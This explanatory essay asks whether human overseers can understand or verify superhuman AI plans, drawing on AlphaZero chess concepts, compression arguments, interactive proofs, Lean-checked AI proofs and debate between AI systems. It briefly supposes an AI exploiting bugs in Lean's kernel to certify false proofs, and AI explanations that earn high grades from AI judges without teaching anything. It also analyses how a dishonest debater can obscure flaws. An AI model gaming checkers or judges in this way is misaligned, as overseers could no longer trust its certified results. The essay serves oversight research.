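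Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rated lower. At each step t, the network's activity is a list of numbers, z⁺ₜ in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ in a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

The product v · z is a weighted sum of the activity. If it stays higher throughout the preferred line than in the alternative, v may represent a goal of AlphaZero's plan, such as more active pieces. If it stays lower, v may represent something the plan avoids. Each v was a candidate concept. To find advanced ones, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker.

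Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students learned much more from these positions than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

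The other filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from patterns of activity that AlphaZero's games produced in the network, and then from patterns that grandmasters' games produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they weren't necessarily beyond human understanding. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that a network had already learned from examples.

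Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had held world championship titles or still did. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, so all the teaching was by example.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
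|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

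It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up the particular concepts, or just learned to look for strange moves when a puzzle came from AlphaZero. The researchers think the second explanation is less likely for players who search for unobvious moves all the time. They could have tested it by giving some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student networks.

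One puzzle shows how much of this knowledge people can put into words. The grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats to e3. The benefit is hard to see until a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and the pawn's advance has left Black's king exposed. White is then better, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its starting square.

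That justification is good, and a strong player can check it by moving one pawn. In another puzzle illustrating the same concept, White gives up a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. Schut and colleagues found it much harder to say what the two puzzles had in common. They describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, which could describe a great deal of good chess, and they admit that their description may not capture its depth. The grandmaster who studied the concept still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

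People can sometimes justify a single superhuman move in checkable steps even when nobody can define the concept behind it. That may be enough to approve one plan, but not to predict what the AI will propose next.

People still have plenty to learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. After decades of studying with computers, the best humans are still far behind. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that a program starting every game a knight down beat the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, by 14–2. These were fast online games, which favour a computer, but an extra knight is normally a decisive advantage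 between strong players.

### Perfect play that masters could not summarise

Part of a chess program's advantage over people comes from calculating further than they can, rather than from concepts they lack. Endgame databases are the extreme case. To build one, a computer takes every possible arrangement of a few pieces, works backwards from the checkmates, and records who wins from each position and in how many moves. The database for a rook and knight against two knights covers 17,823,400,766 positions with White to move, according to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*. From one of them, White needs 262 accurate moves to win, and the database proves that each move is right without containing any strategy.

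Donald Michie, whose rule-producing programs had put experts' decisions into words, wanted to know whether people could master a chess endgame with the help of a perfect player. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes the efforts of John Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar and a strong player, but not a master. Roycroft had already learned to win with a rook against a knight, and he played perfectly when researchers tested him.

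Roycroft then studied the ending with two bishops against a knight. Players had generally thought it was a draw until a database showed in 1983 that the bishops nearly always win. He had unlimited access to the database but achieved only partial mastery. He divided one of the longest wins into five phases. He called the fourth, which lasts more than 20 moves, "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult" and at times mysterious. This description would give little help to a player who reached that phase.

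The next ending, a queen against two bishops, seemed even harder. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and analysts a perfect 71-move win and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the others were awed by the problem, though some may have been busy.

The three analysts disagreed about the structure of the win. One found no phases. Another found three, with breaks after moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third put the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60. If the win really had phases, the two analysts who divided it should have put at least one break near the same move.

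The analyst who found breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60 doubted that they were real. "We 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" he asked. He recognised every manoeuvre he listed, but saw no pattern that would tell a player which one to use next, and suspected there wasn't one. If he was right, the difficulty comes from the length of the description, not from a missing concept, and whether a shorter description exists is a mathematical question.

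This was a severe test, however, because the masters had only one example to work from. The same analyst said he would have liked more, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had several examples of each. He also pointed out that a player needs only an organised procedure that works, not the shortest win. He thought players had already learned something valuable from the computer, which was that they could win this ending except from one known defensive position and perhaps a few related ones. Players who knew this would keep trying where they might once have agreed to a draw.

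Published analysis of a database can also help in a real game. Jan Timman and Jon Speelman, both on Roycroft's list of 13, adjourned a game at Linares in 1992 in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. *A Database as a Second* describes how Timman prepared with publications on the computer's analysis and won. It also says that databases had otherwise hardly affected grandmasters' play.

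### Michie's test for an explanation

Michie proposed a standard for judging whether a machine has really taught people anything. Weak machine learning improves the machine's own performance. Strong machine learning also states what the machine has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning has to go further and measurably improve how well people perform. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, express the test as a difference between two groups:

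effect of explanation = average score of people who studied the machine's explanation − average score of people who studied only the examples

Both groups answer new questions without their notes. If people who studied only the examples average 60% and those who also had the explanation average 72%, the effect of the explanation is 12 percentage points. The examples-only group is needed because people learn from examples even without an explanation. The AlphaZero study had no such comparison group, so it can't show that its selection of puzzles taught grandmasters more than any other set of AlphaZero's moves would have.

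Several systems have passed the test, including one that explained a game, but people had to write the templates that turned the machine's rules into English. Ai and colleagues tried to replace the templates with language models. A program learned to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to dividing the possible faults in half. Language models then explained this strategy in plain English. The language models that graded the explanations preferred them to the older template-based ones, which had helped people in earlier experiments.

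Of the 144 people in the final analysis, 40 learned only from examples with feedback, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead of the models'. The groups did not differ reliably on circuits or on two related puzzles. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than the others, but the models' explanations made no difference. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

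Explanations can also worsen people's performance. Ai and colleagues cite their 2021 finding that this happens when an explanation takes more effort to absorb than the problem takes to solve. They suspect that the language models' thorough explanations overwhelmed some readers, and that the models grading the explanations didn't penalise this enough.

The explanations earned high grades without teaching anything, which is worrying for an overseer because training that rewards an AI for explanations a judge rates highly may produce more like them. The grid operator could use Michie's test instead. One group of engineers would read the AI's reasons for closing the substation, while another would see only which substations the AI had closed in a range of simulated grids. Both groups would then predict how new grids would cope with a cold winter. If the engineers who had read the reasons did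 no better, their feeling of having understood the plan would be very weak evidence that they had.

### How a ten-year plan differs from a game

People studying superhuman play have had the most success learning evaluations of particular positions, reasons for single moves, and some recurring ideas that well-chosen examples can teach. They have had much less success with long sequences in which each move is easy to follow but nobody can explain their order. A ten-year plan for a power grid has both kinds of content. Engineers might learn why one substation is less important than it looks and still not understand why it should close in year three rather than year six.

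An AI's plan for a power grid may in one respect be easier to explain than AlphaZero's chess. People designed the grid, and a planner built on a language model would have learned from a great deal of human writing about power grids, whereas AlphaZero developed its concepts without any contact with human players.

In other respects, superhuman plans are much easier to examine in games. The rules are exact, so a player who doubts a move can try every reply that seems dangerous, knowing that nothing outside the board will interfere. Yudkowsky expected superhuman solutions to be even harder to understand where people don't fully know the rules, because the solutions may work by means that nobody could foresee. Players can also repeat a position as often as they like, but the operator can rebuild the grid only once.

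Above all, players agree on who has won. The researchers marked a grandmaster's answer correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This was reasonable because AlphaZero has a record of winning games, but the grid planner has no such record. When AlphaGo made mistakes in the fourth game, everyone knew by the end of the day that it had lost.

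## What mathematics says about explaining and checking

The chess analyst who found no real pattern in a 71-move win suspected that the win had no short description. Mathematicians can make this idea exact, and some researchers have used it to argue that certain AI decisions can't have explanations. But mathematics also shows that people can check an answer without being able to find it themselves or understand how someone else found it.

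### Most strings have no short description

The description length of a string of 0s and 1s, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has a short description, because a program can print "1" in a loop. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is.

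A simple count proves that strings like the coin tosses are the normal case. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits. To shorten one by more than ten bits, someone needs a program of at most 89 bits, and the number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁸⁹ = 2⁹⁰ − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 (2¹⁰) has such a short description. The same limit holds for longer strings.

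Plans and power grids aren't random, so the reasons for a plan need not be as impossible to summarise as a typical long string. Thirty years of load readings, for example, compress well because demand follows regular patterns.

A short description may also be useless to a person. A few pages of code can generate a whole endgame database, so the 71-move win has a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, which ignores running time. That description doesn't help a player, because running the program takes an enormous number of steps. The analyst was looking for a short description he could apply at the board, and the count can't show whether one exists.

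There is also no general method for calculating description length. Finding a short program that outputs a string proves that the string has a short description, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Gregory Chaitin showed that every consistent set of axioms has a fixed limit, and that the axioms can't prove any particular string's description length to be above it. So if the grid AI reported that its reasons for closing the substation couldn't be stated briefly, the engineers couldn't count on a proof of that either.

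### From strings to decisions

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same count to argue that some decisions of a superintelligent AI will never have explanations, even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision comes entirely from the model and its input data, so a single number can encode everything that produced it.
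2. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the model itself, or it is just a copy.
3. A fully accurate explanation has to keep all the information relevant to the decision, so it amounts to compression without loss.
4. Some numbers have no shorter encoding.
5. So some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and useful.

The argument encodes the whole model, but its conclusion is about single decisions, and most of a model may be irrelevant to a particular decision. The argument also shows only that incompressible numbers exist, not that any decision an AI would make corresponds to one.

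Yampolskiy's own example makes the demand for complete accuracy look too strict. A lender's AI considers a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant and explains its decision with the two most important. He objects that the other 98 contributed too, and that the two alone might have led to a different decision. But suppose the lender adds up points and approves anyone who scores at least 60. This applicant gets 90 for income and savings, and the other 98 facts can take away at most 25. The two facts then guarantee approval, although the explanation leaves out nearly everything the system considered. Such a limit is harder to establish for a neural network, which doesn't simply add up points, but the counting argument doesn't rule it out.

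He accepts that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but objects that it would then sometimes pass over the best one. An operator might be willing to accept that drawback.

Yampolskiy also argues that people wouldn't understand some of the accurate explanations an AI could give. Ideally, he says, an explanation proves the decision was right, as when a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing a forced checkmate in 12 moves. Other proofs could be too long or complex for anyone to follow. This is plausible, but he supports it partly by suggesting that a concept might require an IQ above 250, which nobody has ever scored. IQ scores rank people and don't measure how hard a concept is.

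Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, also treats explanations as compression. People can absorb only so much, so explanations have to leave out a larger share of a model as it grows. But Sarkar points out that people explain themselves well enough despite having very complicated brains. An employee who says she was late because her bus was cancelled leaves out almost everything that happened in her head, but her manager doesn't need to know it. How much an explanation can omit depends on the question, and the engineers are asking why this substation should close, not how the planner works.

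Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states more exactly what compression loses. He treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. Writing K for description length, his central theorem is that

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant. The proof takes a few lines. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f, and f would not be as complex as the theorem supposes.

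This result is about whole systems. Engineers who sum up the planner in a simple rule can expect exceptions, but the theorem guarantees only one, which could be a grid that nobody will ever build. For a single decision, Rao proves that matching the system near one input never requires a more complex explanation than matching it everywhere. If the engineers care only about their own grid, a program that always prints "close the substation" matches the planner perfectly. That program counts as an explanation under Rao's definition, which only requires reproducing the system's answers, but it doesn't give an overseer the reasons they want.

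Rao also calculates how long an explanation might have to be for a system whose output varies smoothly with its inputs. His method divides each input's range into steps and lists an output for each combination of steps. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 entries and 20 inputs need 10²⁰. This method works for any such system, but some systems can be described much more briefly. For example, one line would be enough to describe a planner that responded only to the sum of its 20 inputs.

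He concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. This is a good argument against requiring a simple and exact account of everything a planner would do, but it isn't an argument against requiring reasons for each closure.

### Running out of time to explain

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, do model the explanation of one thing at a time. Their explainer knows N concepts, K of which the listener shares, and explains a new concept by linking it to a shared one. The difficulty is that the explainer doesn't know which concepts are shared and has to try them in turn. For example, an engineer might explain a diagnostic program to a doctor by starting with the mathematics of how it learned. The program combines the verdicts of many decision trees, so it would have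 been better to compare it to getting second opinions. On average, the number of attempts needed is

N / (K + 1)

If the explainer knows 300 concepts, this comes to about 27 attempts when the listener shares 10 of them and 100 when the listener shares only two. An explainer who learns another 300 concepts that the listener lacks needs twice as many attempts, so in this model greater expertise makes explaining harder.

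Attempts take time, and each failure suggests that the parties share few concepts. If every amount of overlap seems equally likely at the start, the first attempt has a one in two chance of working, but if it fails, the second has only about a one in three chance. Giving up can therefore become sensible even when a shared concept exists. This can happen even though both parties are honest, communicate perfectly and have no tacit knowledge.

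Truong and colleagues think people may therefore always need to trust AI to some extent, and suggest that AI systems earn this trust through track records in particular fields. But explanation fails in their model because it takes too much time and effort, and an explainer who kept going would eventually find any shared concept. The explainer also never asks what the listener knows. An AI trained on a great deal of engineers' writing could ask, and could guess much better than chance. In another respect the model is too optimistic, because the listener accepts a chain of links of any length, while an overseer would have to check each link.

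### A reason behind every coincidence

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, has proposed a conjecture that suggests explanations exist. It starts from the informal principle, which many mathematicians accept, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it.

The centre's "no-coincidence" conjecture makes this precise for circuits that scramble strings of bits without ever giving two inputs the same output. A circuit that scrambles 30 bits has just over a million inputs that end in ten 0s. If the scrambling were random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten 0s, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is around e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. If none does, something about the circuit's structure presumably explains it. According to the conjecture,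 every circuit with no such outputs has an explanation of manageable length that a single fast checking program would accept, while for 99% of random circuits the program would accept no explanation.

The explanation here is a string of bits for a program to check, and people might not be able to make sense of it. It doesn't have to be a proof, because the program is allowed to be wrong about a few random circuits. It concerns how a system behaves across all its inputs. One substation closure isn't a striking regularity, but a planner never proposing a grid that failed in a million simulated winters would be. If the conjecture is true and something like it holds for neural networks, engineers might be able to use their tools to confirm that there was a reason for this record without learning what it was.

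### Checking an answer without finding it

In 1876, Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number, but he didn't find any numbers that divide it. Frank Nelson Cole found two in 1903:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

According to a well-known story, Cole presented his factorization of 2⁶⁷ − 1 without saying a word. He worked out the number on one side of a blackboard, multiplied its two factors on the other, and sat down. He later said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. The factors are a certificate, because anyone who can multiply can confirm the result.

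Most mathematical claims don't come with an easily checked certificate, but a formal proof can serve as one. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, which breaks the argument into steps small enough for a computer to check. The user has to understand what the theorem states and trust the checker, whose core is a fairly small program called the kernel, but doesn't have to understand the proof.

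Some proofs are too long to write out. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful prover and uses randomness to catch lies. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the balls differ, although he still can't see the difference and his friend may be unable to describe it.

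Around 1990, computer scientists found interactive proofs for claims that would take far too long to check directly, such as the claim that a logical formula with 100 variables is false for all 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. The checker turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and asks the prover for the total over all assignments, which should be 0.

In a two-variable example, the formula "x and y" becomes x·y, and its values over the four assignments add up to 1. Suppose the prover lies and says they add up to 2.

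1. The checker asks for the total over both values of y, written as a formula in x. The honest answer is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 1. To match the lie, the prover might answer 2x.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 10, while the honest one would have given 5.
3. With x fixed at 5, the checker asks for a formula in y. The honest answer is 5y, but the prover now needs values that add up to 10 and might answer 10y.
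4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 30. The checker multiplies 5 by 3, gets 15 and knows that the prover lied.

This prover would have escaped detection only if the checker had picked 0, where the false formula and the correct one have the same value. A formula with 100 variables needs 100 rounds, and the chance of a false claim going undetected is tiny if the checker picks from a large enough range. Adi Shamir extended the method to every question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, such as who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, draws on the same theory.

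This result is remarkable for an overseer because the checker never has to understand the prover's methods or trust its honesty. But the prover may need an impractical amount of computing power, the claim has to be exact, and the checker has to do a calculation in the last step without the prover's help.

### Ramanujan's notebooks

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a famous example of someone whose insight exceeded his ability to explain it. He filled notebooks with thousands of results, mostly without proofs, and legend has it that they came to him in inexplicable flashes. Other mathematicians have since verified most of them without being able to think as he did. Checking was necessary because some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong.

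In one story, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The numbers to the left of a certain house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. He immediately gave an answer that covered streets of every length, and said he had known on hearing the problem that the solution was a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction.

The answer for this street is house 204 of 288, and adding up the numbers confirms it, with 20,706 on each side. His insight can also be unpacked. If the house is number m of n, the condition simplifies to m² = n(n + 1)/2. Setting x = 2n + 1 and y = 2m turns this into

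x² − 2y² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which number theorists have long solved with continued fractions. The fractions 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408 are successively closer to the square root of 2, and the last gives n = 288 and m = 204. An experienced number theorist might well see the connection within a minute, and Ramanujan knew continued fractions extremely well.

The story about the taxi has a similar explanation. When G. H. Hardy told his colleague Ramanujan that he had come in taxi number 1729, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, who has worked through all 3,542 results in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before Cambridge, says that Ramanujan had already written this fact down. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step rather than having results simply come to him.

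If Berndt is right, Ramanujan is weak evidence for premise 1, because much of what looked inexpressible was work he hadn't shown. Even if the legend is right, he is no evidence for premise 4, because people could accept his theorems without an explanation of how he found them. His case would be a problem only for a more ambitious kind of oversight, in which overseers must be able to reach the AI's conclusions themselves. Understanding how someone else's intuition works could take much longer than checking what it produced.

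### Proofs that arrived before anyone understood them

In 2026, AI systems began to produce important theorems faster than mathematicians could absorb them. Some of the AI systems' ideas were easy to explain. Suppose the grid operator wants the cheapest set of lines that connects every substation, which mathematicians call a minimum spanning tree. An engineer can check a proposed tree by confirming that each line left out costs at least as much as every line on the tree's route between the same two substations. Computer scientists had long known how to find the tree in time proportional to the size of the network, but only by using random choices.

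On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted an algorithm that does it without random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the ideas, then simplified and clarified them. Experts had failed to solve this problem for decades, so the case counts against the view that an AI's best ideas are beyond explanation. But it is a favourable case for explanation, because a proof already consists of statements. The researchers didn't need to know how the model came up with the ideas.

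The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. A day later, Aaronson could give a rough outline, in which a difficult compression step leads to diagonalization, one of the field's oldest techniques.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI had released in October with several hundred other results, was much harder to read. The conjecture concerns which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She complained of irrelevant citations and unexplained steps, and had to ask Astra to assemble one key claim from pieces scattered across the paper. An editor could fix these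 writing faults. She also found that the proof centred on a strange recursive construction, which she called "alien craziness". This difficulty is closer to a missing concept, but she expected to learn from the construction and thought there might be a more natural proof.

The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge made with Claude and released on 20 November. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the Lean community confirmed it the next day with several independent checkers. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, reading it would take 10,000 hours, or more than five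 years of full-time work. But Alpöge made no effort to keep the proof short and bets that most of it is unnecessary, so its length shows little about how long the shortest proof would be.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. They want that understanding for its own sake, and don't need it to know that the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof was secure, although nobody could read it. On the day he released it, another mathematician posted a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, 940 pages long and written without AI. People could read Masullo's proof, but Torres reports that within hours readers using AI models had found problems that put it in doubt.

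A certificate can still mislead people about what it certifies. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any AI-generated proof in Lean:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can deal with most of this, but only someone who understands the subject can judge whether the statement means what it should. The last question matters because Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use flaws in Lean to prove something false, though he had seen no sign of this happening. Several AI results had needed to be retracted, but none of those had a Lean certificate.

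A sound certificate may not show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose work Torres summarises, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof. A reader could rely on the theorem and still learn the wrong reason for it from the written proof.

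OpenAI had kept these things apart in August, when it published ten other proofs by Astra. Willison (2026) describes three kinds of document: Lean code, a paper presenting the solutions, and an account by a language model that "reconstructs how the proof came together" from the unpublished reasoning. The Lean code is a certificate and the paper gives a justification. The third document is offered as something like a faithful explanation, but readers can't confirm that from the other two, because a proof can be correct however it was found.

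### The conditions in a plan's proof

Lean's mathematical library contained a formal version of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis before Alpöge's proof appeared, but nobody has formalized the claim that the country will be better off without the substation.

The engineers could ask the AI to prove something narrower. For example, it might prove that if demand in the district grows by no more than 2% a year and two new lines open on time, every line will stay within its limit for ten years after the closure. A computer could check the proof, even if it ran to millions of steps. The engineers would only have to read the statement and make sure it described their grid.

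They would also have to believe its conditions. At 2% a year, demand grows by about 22% in ten years, and neighbouring lines with 25% to spare could carry it. At 3%, it grows by about 34%, which is more than those lines could carry. The growth rate depends on how many people buy electric cars, whether a factory moves away and what the next government does about gas heating. The engineers can't check it by multiplying, as anyone could with Cole's factors. An interactive proof wouldn't help either, because the checker has to calculate the last value independently, and the engineers can only wait to see what demand turns out to be.

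The AI's success in mathematics is also poor evidence that its forecasts are reliable. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the skill needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Even if the skill extends to power grids, the AI can't prove to the engineers that the factory will stay.

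## Knowledge learned from data that has no step-by-step argument

The grid AI can't prove to the engineers that the factory will stay, but it may have good reason to think so. It could have learned from the histories of thousands of factories which kinds tend to move, without keeping the histories or forming a rule it could state. Alignment researchers ran into this form of the tacit-knowledge problem while testing debate between AI systems.

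### What two debaters can do for a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduces debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, give the judge different answers. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. Training then rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

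The judge never sees a full comparison of Alaska and Bali, let alone of every other destination. But if Alice had known of a better place than Alaska, she should have started with it, and if she had known of a worse problem with Bali, she should have raised that one. A single line of argument between strong debaters is therefore evidence about all the arguments they didn't use. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can guess from the score who is the better player. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say is an empirical question in any particular setting.

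They also worked out what debate could achieve in theory. Suppose the judge is a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can settle only fairly easy questions. With two perfect debaters, it can also settle questions whose answer is yes exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

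Alice can make a statement x₁ and, whatever Bob replies (x₂), answer with a further statement x₃, and so on until the judge H decides in her favour. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the questions for which she can do this make up the class PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir's interactive proofs cover the same class with a single prover.

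For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below a million. The correct count is 78,498, but Alice says 78,499. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on, until after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition in each round and test whether that one number is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question that debate can settle, the number of checks the judge needs to make grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

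These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called them "analogies only". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies debates in which the judge is sometimes wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a learner's error rate can come close to the rate of wrong labels. The paper proves that in some debate problems, the learner makes many times as many mistakes as the judge.

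Irving and colleagues also foresaw trouble with concepts that the judge doesn't understand. If a concept has exact rules, as in mathematics, the judge can check that the debaters follow them. But people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, and those are hard to debate.

### Two ways of knowing something

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in 2020 in which people played the AI systems and debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics than they did. Some tricks were easy to stop. One debater, for example, used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of an argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. In an interview with Filan, Barnes explained a remedy that would work for AI debaters. Researchers would save a copy of the debater as it made a statement, then ask the copy what the statement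 meant. The copy would have no information about which meaning would turn out to be convenient.

Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, step-by-step reasoning, such as logic or calculation, and learning from data and generalising. Debate verifies claims by step-by-step reasoning. They observed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check. An argument that uses an expert's concepts can be much shorter than one a layperson could follow, and the expert may trust those concepts because of experience, without having derived them from anything simpler.

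Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who says that one is more likely to solve a physics problem correctly by working with energy rather than forces. The debater has no proof of this, but has tried both approaches on many problems. The opponent says that forces have worked better. To settle the matter, a judge would have to go through all the problems.

Debate could handle this in principle. The debater could say how often the energy method had worked in each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge whichever figure was false, as Bob did with the primes. But neither debater is likely to remember these figures, because an efficient learner keeps the habit and discards the examples that formed it. The whole training record is therefore an argument for the energy method, but the debaters can no longer look up the parts of it they need.

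The debater who prefers energy is a better case for premise 2, that superhuman competence is even more tacit than human competence, than a model's wrong account of how it adds 36 and 59. The addition had a short explanation that the model failed to give. The debater has said everything there is to say, and it still isn't enough for someone who hasn't seen the data.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

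Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a debater could defend knowledge learned from data by giving a very long argument in simple steps, and that the opponent could point out any false step. They found that the opponent often can't, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes.

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a standard test shows that the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Like Lucas in 1876, she knows that factors exist without knowing what they are. The dishonest debater says no and offers two claims:

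1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than a certain number X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X, apart from itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't say which. If she could reliably tell, she could keep narrowing the range until she found a factor. The dishonest debater says that her proof also contains a mistake he can't find. The two complaints look alike to the judge. If the judge follows either argument down to a single small claim, that claim will almost certainly be true, so checking it reveals very little.

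Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the proof that the test works is short and much easier to search for errors than the range of possible factors. They were more worried about physics, where honest arguments were also long and easy to undermine. Two honest arguments they had only partly written out already had around 30 steps each, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater. If an argument depends on 60 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion.

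Random checks don't help much either. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is false and the judge checks 20 of them, the chance of finding the false one is 2%.

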